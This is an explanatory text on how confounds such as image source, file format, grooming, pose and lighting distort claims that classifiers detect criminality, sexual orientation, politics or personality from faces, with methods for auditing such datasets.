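Differences in file format can distort tests of programs that detect AI-generated pictures. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) describes a test set in which all the real faces used one set of JPG compression settings and all the artificial faces another. A program could separate the two groups by reading the settings stored at the start of each file, without examining the pictures themselves. In *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026), a detector seemed to improve when the researchers compressed the pictures heavily, even though compression destroys information. The real pictures had started as JPGs and the artificial ones as PNGs, so further compression did less damage to the real pictures at first. This difference made the detector look better.

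### Telling two collections apart

Bowyer and colleagues ran a two-step experiment to show how easily a classifier can learn the source of a picture. They labelled 1,721 front-facing mugshots from the NIST collection as "criminal" and 1,721 faces from a research collection called Labeled Faces in the Wild as "non-criminal".

They described each picture with a simple method called a histogram of oriented gradients. It divides a picture of 128 by 128 dots into 256 small squares and counts how strongly the edges in each square run in each of ten directions. The method then groups the squares into overlapping blocks of four. There are 15 rows of 15 blocks, so each face becomes a list of

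$$15 \times 15 \times 4 \times 10 = 9{,}000$$

numbers. Bowyer and colleagues gave these lists to a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest gap between two groups. After training on 60% of the pictures, it labelled 95.86% of the rest correctly.

This first step can't show what the classifier had learned. The score would also have been high if criminals had a recognisable look, because the mugshots show people the police had arrested. In the second step, Bowyer and colleagues took 689 faces from a third collection, FERET, prepared them in the same way and gave them to the unchanged classifier. It labelled 63% of them "criminal", although Bowyer and colleagues expected that few or none of these people had ever been convicted of a crime.

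A model that could recognise criminals should have flagged almost nobody in FERET. The most likely explanation is that many FERET pictures resemble mugshots more than they resemble the pictures in Labeled Faces in the Wild, perhaps because of pose or lighting. The test shows that a classifier much simpler than Hashemi and Hall's network can get within about a percentage point of their result without learning to recognise criminals. It doesn't prove that their network used the same cues, since their non-criminal pictures came from other collections. According to Bowyer and colleagues, none of the papers that claim to detect criminality from faces included a check like the second step.

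Experiments with people can have the same flaw. In an earlier study at Cornell University, people seemed able to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. The criminals' pictures were mugshots, and the others were photographs of students on campus.

### Wu and Zhang's replies

Wu and Zhang had anticipated some of these objections. Critics noticed that only some of the men in the published examples wore white collars. Wu and Zhang replied that the classifiers had received only the cropped faces, which answers that particular objection.

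They had also tried to remove traces of the camera and of compression by cleaning up the JPG marks with software and then adding random noise to mask anything that remained. The network's accuracy fell from 89.51% to 82.65% with faint noise and to 76.88% with noise that a person could see. In another test, three simpler classifiers received only the positions of landmarks such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. They scored between 79% and 84% without noise and between 77% and 79% with the visible noise.

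These tests make it unlikely that hidden camera traces explain most of the result, but they don't remove every difference between the sources. Expression and camera angle can still affect the positions of facial landmarks, as they could in Wang and Kosinski's study, and adding random noise won't remove those effects.

Wu and Zhang used their random-label test to answer a different criticism, that with so few pictures the classifiers might have overfitted, or memorised their training pictures. They gave each face a random label and repeated the whole experiment, and average accuracy fell to 48%. They got similar results when they randomly split the criminals into two groups, and when they did the same with the non-criminals. If their procedure could produce high scores from accidental patterns, it should have produced some here. The test therefore supports what the cross-validation had already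 suggested, that the original 89.51% reflected a real difference between the two sets of pictures.

Randomly relabelling the photos doesn't show why a model can tell criminals from non-criminals. In Bowyer and colleagues' example, hat colour, black or white, predicts who is labelled a criminal. After random relabelling, about half of the people wearing each colour are labelled criminals, so hat colour no longer predicts the label and accuracy falls to 50%. The same would happen if criminals had distinctive jaws instead. We would therefore expect a result like Wu and Zhang's 48% under either explanation.

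A more careful way to reveal a confound, used by Chaibub Neto (2018) in *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding*, is to shuffle the labels only among people who share the suspected confound. For sex, this means shuffling men's labels among men and women's among women. Sex then predicts the label as well as before, but the shuffling breaks any other link between the pictures and the label. After many rounds of shuffling and retraining, the average score gives an idea of how well the model can do through the confound alone. In one simulation with no real signal, the AUC on the true labels was about 75%, but the shuffled labels produced similar scores. In another, with a real signal and no confound, the shuffled scores centred on 50% and the score on the true labels was above 80%.

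A later paper, *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders* (2019), warns that this method can give biased estimates of how much a confound contributes. A high shuffled score is therefore safer to treat as a warning of possible confounding than as a measure of its size.

Even this method can't rescue a study in which source and label match perfectly. Let $X$ be some feature of a picture, $Y$ its label, $C$ its source and $Y^*$ the label after shuffling within each source. Chaibub Neto proves that

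$$\text{pCov}(X, Y \mid C) = \text{Cov}(X, Y) - E[\text{Cov}(X, Y^*)]$$

Covariance, written Cov, measures how much two quantities rise and fall together, and $E$ means the average over many shuffles. The left side is the part of the relationship between feature and label that remains after accounting for the source. In Wu and Zhang's data, all the police pictures have one label and all the web pictures have the other. Shuffling labels within each source therefore changes nothing, so $Y^*$ always equals $Y$ and the right side is zero. It would be zero even if criminals did have different jaws. No analysis of these pictures can show whether a difference between the two groups comes from the faces or from the source of the pictures.

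Wu and Zhang apologised for not controlling for social class, which they couldn't do because the details were confidential, and guessed that accuracy would fall if someone did. This seems likely, since about half of the non-criminals had university degrees and many of their pictures came from professional websites. Wu and Zhang also called it "a serious oversight" to have treated court convictions as the truth about who is a criminal. They opposed any practical use of the method, and calculated that a man it flagged would have only a 4.39% chance of being a criminal.

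Their original paper had said that the high accuracy could "only be explained by intrinsic separability" of the two sets of pictures. The sets are clearly separable, but the paper gives no good reason to think that crime is what separates them.

### How to check a collection

The first step is to make a table of everything known about how each picture was obtained and compare it with the labels. Useful columns include the website or institution, the date, the camera, the file format, the compression settings, the original size, and who took and chose the picture. Bowyer and colleagues propose that journals reject any paper in which pictures with different labels come entirely from different sources. This rule is a sensible minimum but too lenient on its own.

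Suppose that a collection for the violinist model looks like this:

| Source | Violinists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestra websites | 900 | 100 |
| Staff badges | 100 | 900 |

Both sources contain both labels, so the collection passes. But a model that recognises only the source, and calls everyone on an orchestra website a violinist, will have an accuracy of 90%. Its AUC will be 90% as well. In a random pair, the violinist comes from an orchestra website and the other person from a staff badge 81% of the time, and the two share a source 18% of the time, which counts as a tie:

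$$0.9 \times 0.9 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9) = 0.90$$

If the table has many columns, an evaluator can train a simple classifier on the table alone. If the classifier scores nearly as well as the face model, the face model's score is not good evidence of a signal in the face.

The table will miss anything that nobody recorded, so the next test uses parts of the pictures that shouldn't matter. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (Erukude, Joshi and Shamir, 2024) describes an experiment in which a network had to identify people in Yale Faces B, a standard collection for testing face recognition, from only a seemingly blank 20-by-20-pixel corner of each photograph. It was right about 87.8% of the time, compared with about 3.6% for guessing. Tightly cropped faces have no blank corner, so Erukude and colleagues suggest filtering the whole picture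 in ways that affect its visible content and its background traces differently.

Sometimes one crude measurement is enough to reveal a problem with where the pictures came from. Bowyer and colleagues describe a popular collection used in research on recognising relatives. It contained pairs of parents and children, and both faces in each pair came from the same photograph. Comparing the colours in the two pictures, without analysing the faces, detected kinship better than several published methods.

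Another useful test is to train a model to identify the source of pictures that all have the same label. Wu and Zhang could have done this with their 330 wanted notices and 400 pictures from a city police department. If a network easily told the two sets apart, that would suggest that differences between sources were easy to detect, although the two groups of men might also differ in other ways. Saleknia and Sabokrou note that researchers now use source prediction to check collections ranging from brain scans to licence plates. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a network identified almost perfectly which of four collections a chest X-ray came from, when guessing would be right 25% of the time. A result like this shows that a disease model could use the source as a shortcut. Whether a particular model does so depends on how closely the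 sources match the labels.

If these checks fail, the best remedy is to collect both groups again through one channel. Saving every picture in the same way takes less work and is also worth doing. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) describes converting real and artificial pictures to JPG with identical settings, so that the file format couldn't reveal which were real. But the breast X-rays from different hospitals kept traces of their origin even after identical preparation, so it is safer to match the pictures when they are taken. The result with Yale Faces B also suggests that using one laboratory isn't enough. If researchers photograph all the violinists on Monday and everyone else on Tuesday, the light or the camera settings may change overnight, so they should photograph the two groups in a mixed order.

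Bowyer and colleagues suggest two designs for anyone who still wants to study criminality. The first compares identical twins, only one of whom has a criminal record. This would control for age, sex, ethnicity and genes, but the pictures would still have to come from the same source. If one twin's picture were a mugshot and the other's a holiday photograph, a model could tell them apart by the type of picture instead of the face. The second design compares someone with a criminal record to the most similar-looking person without one in the same group photograph, such as a team picture, so that the camera, file format and occasion are the same for both. Bowyer and colleagues add that an independent party should hold back the test pictures and limit the number of attempts, so that researchers can't keep adjusting a model until it happens to do well.

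Wang and Kosinski's main study does much better on these checks than either study of criminality, because the pictures of gay and straight people came from the same dating site. But the users chose what to wear, how to hold the camera and whether to smile.

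## Look for cues of grooming, pose and lighting

Presentation cues are easier to audit than traces of a camera or a website, because anyone can see most of them. The audit has four steps:

1. List the cues that might differ between the groups. It helps to look through the pictures, average each group into a composite and ask members of the groups.
2. Measure each cue in every picture, using software or people who don't know the labels.
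3. Work out how well each cue predicts the label alone, and how well all of them do together.
4. Remove or alter the cues and score the pictures again.

For a cue that is either present or absent, step 3 takes one line of arithmetic. Suppose that a share $p_1$ of one group and a smaller share $p_2$ of the other have the cue. The obvious rule is to pick the person who has it, and to flip a coin if both or neither do. Its AUC is

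$$\text{AUC} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(p_1 - p_2)$$

If 70% of violinists and 30% of other people tie their hair back, hair alone gives an AUC of 70%.

Step 4 has two versions. An evaluator can photograph the same violinists with their hair down and give the new pictures to the unchanged model. If the violinists' scores drop, the model was using hair. The evaluator can also choose pictures so that tied-back hair is equally common in both groups, and train a new model on them. The new model's score shows whether the pictures contain other cues. A model can fail the first test even if a new one would pass the second, because it may have relied on hair when other cues were available.

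### Make-up, hair and glasses

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues started from Wang and Kosinski's composite faces. The composite straight woman seemed to wear eyeshadow, unlike the composite lesbian, and the composite gay man had visible glasses. To see whether such differences exist outside the dating site, they asked their 8,000 Americans 77 yes/no questions through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs.

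They then tried to pick out the lesbian from pairs of women using the answers alone. If exactly one of the two wore eyeshadow, they guessed she was straight, and otherwise they flipped a coin. This was right 63% of the time, which by the formula above means a gap of about 26 percentage points in eyeshadow use. Guessing by height had been right only 51% of the time. They also trained a simple classifier on seven questions: whether a woman wears eyeshadow, ever uses make-up, has long hair, has short hair, uses coloured lipstick, likes how she looks in glasses and works outdoors. It was right about 70% of the time on people it hadn't trained on, close to the 71% that Wang and Kosinski's model scored for women from one photograph.

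Similar AUCs don't show that the model was using make-up and glasses too, just as two students who both get 70% in an exam needn't have answered the same questions correctly. If the survey answers and the model's output contained the same information, combining them would leave the AUC at about 71%. If they were unrelated within each group, combining them would raise it to about 78%, according to the bell-curve formula that relates AUC to the distance between two groups. Nobody can check which is true, because the survey respondents and the dating-site users were different people.

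The survey answers also differ from what a photograph shows. A woman who sometimes wears make-up may not be wearing any in her picture, and a picture can show how much she wears and in what colour. The sample included only 253 women who identified as lesbian. The survey shows that a few presentation cues can produce a score like that of Wang and Kosinski's model for women. But Agüera y Arcas and colleagues give no comparable score for men, so the survey doesn't explain the model's higher score of 81% for them.

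The survey is more useful for checking explanations of particular cues. Wang and Kosinski had suggested that gay men have less facial hair because of hormones. Among men under 31, those attracted only to women were 75% more likely to have a beard, goatee or moustache. But same-sex-attracted men in their forties had as much facial hair as their peers, which fits fashion better than hormones. The men attracted only to women were also 29% more likely to work outdoors, which could explain their darker skin. Wearing glasses also seems to be a matter of taste. Among women under 40, those attracted only to men reported defective vision at about the same rate as same-sex-attracted women, but wore contact lenses more often.

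### Camera angle

A low camera angle makes the chin look larger, the nose shorter and the forehead smaller. Wang and Kosinski reported these same differences in straight men compared with gay men, and in lesbians compared with straight women. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues therefore suggest that straight men tend to photograph themselves from slightly below, straight women from above, and gay men and lesbians from directly in front.

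The composites fit this suggestion. Nostrils are easier to see from below, and they are darker in the composite straight man than in the gay man, and in the lesbian than in the straight woman. The eyebrows also change as expected, looking more V-shaped from above and flatter as the camera comes down. If this suggestion is right, camera angle could help explain Wang and Kosinski's result from facial landmarks. The face-recognition network wouldn't necessarily correct for the angle either. Tom White, who had found traces of expression in the network's numbers, also trained a classifier to detect head pose from them. It picked out the faces turned to the right without a mistake in 576 test images.

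However, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues inferred camera angles from averaged faces rather than measuring them in individual pictures. They also cite an early study in which people identified gay men from social media pictures with about 58% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 52% when the researchers used Facebook pictures that the men's friends had posted. The drop suggests that self-presentation matters, but it can't show whether camera angle, grooming or the choice of picture made the difference.

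### Leuner's measurements

Leuner, then a master's student at the University of Pretoria, measured several of these cues in his replication. He downloaded about 500,000 photographs from three dating sites and kept 20,910 of people aged 18 to 35 from many countries. Following Wang and Kosinski's method, he got an AUC of 68% for men and 77% for women from one picture, whereas in the original study men were easier to classify. Leuner suggests that his female sample may have been easier because it included some straight transgender women. Whatever the reason, the reversal makes it hard to treat either pair of scores as a measure of how strongly orientation shows in men's and women's faces.

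The table compares the performance of his models with what single cues could achieve. The last three rows are calculated from his published percentages and correlations, and the head pose calculation assumes normal distributions.

| Information used | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Full picture | 68% | 77% |
| Positions of facial landmarks | 62% | 72% |
| Heavily blurred picture | 63% | 72% |
| Facial hair, yes or no | 56.5% | none had any |
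| Glasses, yes or no | 50% | 58% |
| Best single angle of the head | 59% | 56% |

Several of Leuner's results favour the original claim. Facial hair was more common among straight men (57%) than gay men (44%), but when he balanced it across the two groups and trained a new model, the AUC fell only from 68% to 67%. The score also stayed about the same when he balanced glasses, but that was nearly inevitable because 20% of the men in each group already wore them. Glasses might have mattered for women, since 20% of lesbians and only 4% of straight women wore them, but he had too few straight women with glasses to run the test.

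Leuner also found no strong correlation between orientation and any of the three head angles, and concluded that head pose doesn't track orientation. For men, the correlation with the up-and-down angle was only 0.03, which is evidence against the idea that straight men's selfies are taken from below. But he had already discarded every picture with an up-and-down angle of more than 10 degrees, including the steep selfies that would show the effect best. Sideways tilt correlated with orientation at 0.16 among men. This is weak, but it could give an AUC of about 59% by itself, which isn't negligible next to 68%.

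Leuner's most striking test used six photographs of three people. Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell had each posed twice, changing their glasses and camera angle, and their facial hair or make-up, to fit a gay and a straight stereotype. Three of Leuner's models each gave the same label to both pictures of each person. He put the chance of this at 1 in 512, but that treats the labels as independent coin flips. The models had learned from the same photographs, and a model that leaned toward one label could easily give it to both pictures. An unchanged label can also hide a large change in the score, for example from 0.55 to 0.95. Os Keyes, a researcher on gender and algorithms, said in The Register's *The infamous AI gaydar study was repeated* that three sets of images were far too few to show anything of interest. That seems right, although the result would still mildly surprise anyone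 who thinks glasses and make-up decide the output. A convincing test would use photographs of a few hundred people with and without each cue and report the average change in score.

The landmark results also differ from the original ones. Wang and Kosinski had emphasised the outline of the face, which is hard to alter and predicted orientation at least as well as any other part. In Leuner's data, the eyes were the best predictor and the outline was the worst or among the worst. Keyes notes that make-up and eyebrow grooming could explain why the eyes and eyebrows were informative. The software marks the edges of the eyebrows, so plucking them can change a supposedly anatomical measurement.

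### Blurred pictures and strips of background

For the blurred row of the table, Leuner reduced each cropped face to a grid of five by five coloured squares. Each square has a red, a green and a blue value, so a new classifier received 75 numbers and no usable information about the shape of a nose or jaw. Compared with guessing, it kept most of the full model's advantage:

$$\text{Men: } \frac{63-50}{68-50} \approx 72\% \qquad \text{Women: } \frac{72-50}{77-50} \approx 81\%$$

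The blurred-picture result shows that a similar AUC from an unblurred face is weak evidence for anatomy, because a picture without visible anatomy can produce it too. The percentages don't mean that colour accounts for 72% or 81% of what the full model learned, because advantages over guessing don't add up in this way when cues overlap. If the full model used everything in the blurred picture, and its other cues were unrelated to that picture within each group, the same bell-curve calculation as before would still give those other cues, on their own, an AUC of about 63% for men and 67–68% for women. The full model may also have ignored some of the colour information.

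Leuner found clear differences in brightness, and his composites of gay men and straight women were noticeably brighter. Make-up, lighting, editing or the choice of phone could explain this, and so could skin colour, because he didn't match the groups for ethnicity or country.

The websites could also explain the result. More than 90% of the pictures of gay men and lesbians he downloaded came from two sites with no straight users. His reviewers drew pictures at random within each group, so these sites probably supplied most of the pictures of gay people in the final collection. A difference in how the sites processed pictures, or in where their users lived, would then predict the label. He also split the pictures at random for cross-validation and doesn't mention keeping each person's pictures together, so the models may have benefited from recognising people. These problems weaken the replication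 as evidence for either side.

Dawei Wang (2022), in *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation*, tested images from a dating website. In one test, he covered more and more of each picture until only a thin border of background remained, and the border still predicted orientation better than chance. In another, he reduced each picture to its average red, green and blue brightness, and those three numbers also predicted orientation better than chance. Leuner's similar test, which used a single coloured square, barely beat chance, so the overall colour of a picture may not be much use by itself. Dawei Wang also found that gay users were more likely to wear glasses and that gay men uploaded brighter pictures. The border result matters most here because it shows that cropping a picture to the face can leave useful background at the edges.

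Covering or blurring a face therefore doesn't reliably hide the information, which supports Wang and Kosinski's argument that grooming cues threaten privacy too. They add that people make many grooming choices unconsciously and might have to change how they live to hide them. Dawei Wang concludes that companies and governments should be responsible for protecting privacy, because consumers can't protect themselves.

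### What heat maps can't show

Wang and Kosinski's heat map couldn't separate the shape of an eye from the make-up around it. A heat map can also make a model that uses lighting or camera angle appear to use anatomy. If the model uses brightness, the map may be red on the cheeks, because they are large and catch the light. If it uses camera angle, the map may be red on the chin and nostrils.

The model may still use an area that is marked blue. If gay men's pictures were brighter all over, covering a strip of background would barely change the score, because the face would still show how bright the picture is. But the background could be informative on its own, as in Dawei Wang's test.

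Datta and colleagues measured how much each part of the face contributed to the score of a classifier that separates computer-generated faces edited to look gay from those edited to look straight. They used integrated gradients, a method that gradually turns a blank image into the real one and adds up how much each pixel contributes to the change in the score. Skin accounted for nearly half of the total contribution and hair for about a third, while the eyes and nose together accounted for around 2%. "Skin" could mean complexion, make-up, the shadow of a beard, lighting or the shape of the cheeks, and the method can't distinguish between them.

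To find out which property matters, an evaluator has to change one and keep the others the same. For example, software could brighten a face without altering its outline, or a volunteer could take off make-up and be photographed again under the same lamp. Any change in the model's score would then be much easier to interpret.

### Faces edited to fit a stereotype

Classifiers distinguished "gay" from "straight" edits made by Google's and OpenAI's image generators with 83% to 88% accuracy, although no real person's orientation was involved. Accuracy reached 90% with a third generator, Qwen, and comparisons within the same group again stayed close to 50%.

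Datta and colleagues then tried removing cues. Cropping the pictures to the face left accuracy at 85%, so the differences weren't mainly in the background. The edits had also changed people's expressions, including how wide and how open their mouths were. In a small set of pictures from OpenAI's generator, accuracy was 72% among faces with neutral expressions. But they had defined "neutral" only by how open the mouth was, although the larger difference was in its width, so the 72% may still partly reflect smiling.

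Datta and colleagues ran the same kind of test for criminality by asking the generators to make each person look as if they did or didn't have a criminal record. A classifier told the two groups of OpenAI's pictures apart with about 97% accuracy. Datta and colleagues looked at the pictures and found mugshot backgrounds, police placards and identifying text in the "criminal" group. When they told the generator to leave these out, accuracy fell to about 86%. An evaluator should always inspect the pictures this way, which takes minutes and needs no mathematics.

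These results show that a model can be highly accurate on tightly cropped faces even when nobody in the pictures has the trait. They don't show that Wang and Kosinski's model relied on stereotypes, because an image generator that has to make someone "look gay" will probably exaggerate, while most people on a dating site aren't trying to match a stereotype.

### Personality scores from LinkedIn photographs

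The same audit works for traits other than orientation. *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues, 2025) used an AI model to score 96,909 MBA graduates on the "Big Five" personality traits from one LinkedIn photograph each. The traits are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. An earlier team had trained the model on photographs from volunteers who also answered a personality questionnaire. In that team's tests, the model's scores correlated with the questionnaire results at 0.14 to 0.36, so the two shared 2% to 13% of their variation.

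Guenzel and colleagues worked out which combinations of scores went with higher pay. Men in the top fifth earned 8.4% more in their first job after the MBA than men in the bottom fifth, and for women the gap was 11.8%. A data company estimated the pay from job titles, employers, locations and similar information. Guenzel and colleagues describe the facial features behind the scores as "immutable—or at least difficult to alter". Evidence that the scores reflect grooming, pose or lighting would directly undermine that claim.

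To address this threat, they used software to measure smiling, glasses, blur, digital editing, apparent age and attractiveness. After they adjusted for race and graduation year, the gaps were 10.9% for men and 11.5% for women. Adding the picture measures reduced the gap by 58% for men, to 4.6%, and by 25% for women, to 8.6%. We can't attribute all of this reduction to presentation, because attractiveness depends on anatomy as well as grooming. Also adjusting for age and business school left gaps of 4.3% for men and 4.7% for women.

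The remaining gaps could come from cues they didn't measure. Their list leaves out clothes, hairstyle, make-up, beards and camera angle, all of which probably matter in a business portrait. Measuring how much someone smiles also misses differences in the way people smile, which Witkower, Tian and colleagues link to personality in *Smile variation leaks personality and increases the accuracy of interpersonal judgments*. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Your Face Predict Your Salary?*, an article from the business school where two of the researchers work, includes self-presentation in photographs among the possible links between faces and personality.

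Many of the photographs were probably also taken after the men started the jobs whose pay the photographs supposedly predict. The men finished their MBAs at about 30 on average, but looked about 34 in their photographs. Some graduated as early as 2000, and the researchers collected the data in 2023. A bank might send its new employees to a professional photographer, in which case the job would have shaped the picture.

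Two tests of stability are more encouraging. Guenzel and colleagues ran the model on laboratory photographs of 65 people with neutral and happy expressions. The scores varied less than a third as much within a person as between people, so smiling doesn't seem to determine them. They also compared 273 people's LinkedIn pictures with pictures from their business schools' directories, taken eight years earlier on average. A one-point difference in the directory score went with a difference of 0.57 to 0.69 points in the LinkedIn score. Something about these people's pictures clearly lasted, but it could have been a hairstyle, glasses or a habitual pose.

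They also report that these slopes rise to between 0.93 and 0.96 if the fitted line has to pass through zero. This sounds like near-perfect agreement but means very little. The scores cluster around 0.5, so a line from zero through the middle of the cluster will have a slope close to 1 however scattered the points are. If $m$ is the average score and $s$ the standard deviation, two completely unrelated sets of scores would give a slope of

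$$\frac{m^2}{m^2 + s^2}$$

This value is between 0.93 and 0.95 when the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is between 0.11 and 0.14, as in the main sample. The evidence of stability comes from the ordinary slopes.

In a 2026 version of the paper, Guenzel and colleagues add that people earn more when their photo-based traits match the demands of their occupation. We would expect this if the model measures personality, but it could also happen if successful bankers dress like bankers and the model responds to their clothes.

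A better audit would test the people who answered the personality questionnaire, because pay can't show whether a score measures personality. Researchers could record each person's clothes, hair, make-up, lighting and pose, see how well these details alone predict the questionnaire answers, and check how much the face model adds. They could also have different photographers take pictures of the same people in a T-shirt and in a suit, then compare the scores. If the scores depend partly on clothes and lighting, job applicants could raise them by hiring a photographer, which would weaken Guenzel and colleagues' suggestion that photo-based scores may be harder to manipulate than questionnaires.

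## Repeat the test with standardised photographs

Suppose an evaluator suspects that the violinist model relies on smiles. The evaluator could keep the existing pictures, measure every smile with software, and correct for smiling statistically, or could photograph everyone again with a neutral face.

New photographs give better evidence than a statistical correction, which is only as good as the measurements behind it. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, used simulations to show that when researchers control for a rough measure of one thing and then test whether something else adds information, they often find an effect that isn't there. The problem is worst in large samples, where the error rate can approach 100%, because even a small influence that the rough measure missed will look statistically certain.

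For example, say smiling correlates with playing the violin at 0.30, and the model uses nothing except smiles. The software's measure of smiling is decent but imperfect, and correlates with real smiling at 0.72. It will then correlate with playing the violin at 0.72 × 0.30 = 0.216. After correcting for the software's measure, the correlation between the model's score and playing the violin is still

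$$\frac{0.30 - 0.72 \times 0.216}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.72^2)(1 - 0.216^2)}} \approx 0.21$$

If everyone has the same neutral expression, researchers don't need to measure smiles, and they are less likely to conclude wrongly that the model has found something beyond smiling. A standardised photo session can also remove cues that nobody thought to list, since a plain T-shirt replaces collars, brooches and football shirts. The session may also reveal a signal that grooming had hidden, such as the shape of a jaw under a beard.

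The drawback of standardised photographs is that samples are small, because every person has to come to a studio. The Chicago Face Database, a standard set of neutral portraits with the same lighting and a grey background, has only 597 images, according to *Picturing Perceptions* (2026). With about 600 people, a correlation of 0.2 has a margin of error of about 0.08. A small sample also gives the model fewer examples to learn from, so a low score may be due to too few faces rather than a weak signal.

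### Removing age, sex and ethnicity

Standardised photographs still show age, sex and ethnicity. An evaluator can control for these by matching, which means comparing only people who are alike in all three. If the liberal and the conservative in a pair are both 34-year-old white women, those facts can't help the model tell them apart. Matching is easy to understand, but it excludes everyone without a match. *Confounds in neuroimaging* points out that when two groups differ a lot, this removes many people at the extremes, so the result covers a narrower range of people.

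The alternative is to predict politics from age, sex and ethnicity, and then ask the face model to predict only what is left over:

$$\text{leftover} = \text{actual score} - \text{score predicted from age, sex and ethnicity}$$

If the women in a sample score half a point more liberal than the men on average, the formula subtracts that half point before the face model starts. This method keeps everyone in the study but removes only the differences that the formula includes. For instance, a single yes/no entry for "white" leaves any difference between Black and Asian participants in the scores.

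Adjusting for other traits can also introduce errors. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* describes a model that did slightly better after researchers removed the influence of sex, age and education, although this should have made it do worse. They concluded that the removal procedure had leaked information about these traits back into the predictions. Such leakage is most likely when the traits are strongly related to the outcome and the model uses many features.

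### A million profile pictures

In *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images* (2021), Kosinski used pictures of 1,085,795 people from a dating website and Facebook. He cropped the pictures tightly, turned each face into 2,048 numbers with face-recognition software, and trained a logistic regression to separate self-described liberals from conservatives. Given one liberal and one conservative from among 862,770 American dating-site users, the model could tell which was which 72% of the time. In the other samples, the figure was between 70% and 73%.

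He then kept only pairs of the same sex and ethnicity who were within a year of each other in age. Accuracy fell to 68% on the American dating site and was between 65% and 71% in the other samples (69% overall, according to the abstract). Software had estimated these traits from the pictures, so some pairs were probably mismatched. For 27,023 of the Facebook pictures, Kosinski instead used self-reported age and sex, and ethnicity labels from a research assistant. Accuracy was still 71%, so most of the signal wasn't demographic.

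The abstract compares the 72% with 55% for people, but nobody had shown people these pictures. Kosinski calculated the 55% from a 2013 review of earlier experiments, which used other faces. Munthe (2026), in an extract from a book about the origins of people's beliefs, still compares 73% for the software with 55% for humans. Munthe also misreads 71% as the software's score from cues such as head pose and expression, when it is the score for matched Facebook pairs. Head pose alone gave 58%, expression 57%, and the two combined with glasses and facial hair 59%.

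The gap between 59% and 73% suggests that the model used much more than those four cues. But the software's estimates of pose and expression correlated with human rankings at only 0.72 on average, the figure used in the smiling example. The list also left out make-up, hairstyle and clothes. Kosinski accepts that better measurements of more cues might explain the whole result.

### Smiles and shirt collars in Denmark

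Tight cropping is a poor substitute for standardised photographs. Rasmussen, Ludeke and Klemmensen (2023), in *Using deep learning to predict ideology from facial photographs*, trained networks on portraits of about 3,300 candidates in Danish local elections, using each candidate's party as the label. They cropped and aligned the faces, and converted them to greyscale because in Denmark red stands for the left and blue for the right. But heat maps showed that the network for men was using shirt collars. A second, tighter crop lowered its accuracy from 65% to 61%, the same as the network for women.

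Rasmussen and colleagues also found that candidates who looked happier were more likely to be classified as right-wing, with correlations of 0.17 for men and 0.15 for women. More attractive women were also more likely to be classified as right-wing (0.11), but there was no clear link for men. The attractiveness measure is rough because it came from another network, trained on ratings of other people's faces. Facial width-to-height ratio was not linked to the predictions for men.

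None of these correlations is large enough to explain the predictions on its own, but they show that expression can still matter when a picture contains only a face. Candidates also choose their portraits to win votes, and smiling may help some parties more than others.

### The laboratory study

Kosinski and colleagues took the studio approach with 591 people at a private American university. The participants put on a black T-shirt, took off their jewellery and shaved if necessary. They cleaned their faces until a fresh wipe picked up no make-up, and pulled back their hair with ties, pins and a headband. They sat upright four and a half feet from one camera at eye level. The researchers made sure each participant's head wasn't turned by checking that both ears looked the same size. They told participants to relax their faces while breathing out slowly. An assistant who didn't know the hypothesis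 chose the best of several pictures and cropped it from the hairline to the chin.

Each participant received a score from conservative to liberal, based on five questions about their voting and political views. A face-recognition network reduced each picture to 256 numbers. For each person, a regression trained on everyone else used these numbers to predict the part of the score that age, sex and ethnicity did not explain. The predictions correlated with the actual values at *r* = .22, with a likely range of .15 to .30.

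Adding age, sex and ethnicity back in raised the correlation to .31, about what two unrelated sources of information should give together, since √(.22² + .23²) ≈ .32. However, the researchers supplied those three facts from their records, so .31 doesn't measure how well the model could predict politics from a face. When it predicted the unadjusted political score from the face alone, the correlation was only .21. That is surprisingly low, because faces show sex, and sex by itself predicted politics about as well. The model probably had too few faces (591) to make full use of even an obvious cue, so a larger study might well find a stronger signal.

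The ethnicity adjustment was crude because it only distinguished white participants from everyone else. But the combined correlation was almost the same (.30) among the 436 white participants alone.

### The human raters

For the human comparison, 1,026 American online workers each judged up to five of the faces. Their headline score of .21, almost equal to the algorithm's, comes from averaging 11 raters' judgements of each face. A single rater scored .02, which is indistinguishable from guessing.

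The correlation also varies erratically with the number of raters, and .21 is its highest value. It comes from averaging 11 raters, and only 145 faces had at least that many ratings. The correlation was .10 with eight raters, .16 with 12 and .02 with 13, and fewer faces were usable as the number of raters rose. Even if raters make independent mistakes, averaging 11 of them should raise a single rater's .02 to no more than .02 × √11 ≈ .07, so the .21 was probably partly luck. Raters may also not have tried very hard, since they tended to give similar answers when asked whether someone votes for liberals and whether the same person votes for conservatives.

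### From correlations to pairs

To compare these results with the 72%, we can convert a correlation into pairs. Draw two people at random and ask how often the one with the more liberal prediction really is the more liberal. If predictions and politics both follow bell curves, the answer is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}$$

| Who or what made the prediction | *r* | Pairs ranked correctly |
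|---|---|---|
| Algorithm, demographics removed | .22 | 57% |
| Algorithm plus recorded age, sex and ethnicity | .31 | 60% |
| One human rater | .02 | 51% |
| Best panel of 11 raters | .21 | 57% |

A small signal survived the black T-shirts and face wipes. The algorithm still beat a single rater by about six points. Its advantage almost vanished in the headline figures only because they compare it with the luckiest panel of raters.

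The difference between 72% accuracy and the 57% found with standardised pictures doesn't measure the effect of standardising, because the 57% covers all pairs, including people whose politics barely differ. For the 72% figure, Kosinski left out centrists, Greens, libertarians and people who didn't know their politics, which removed about half of the dating site's users and made the task easier.

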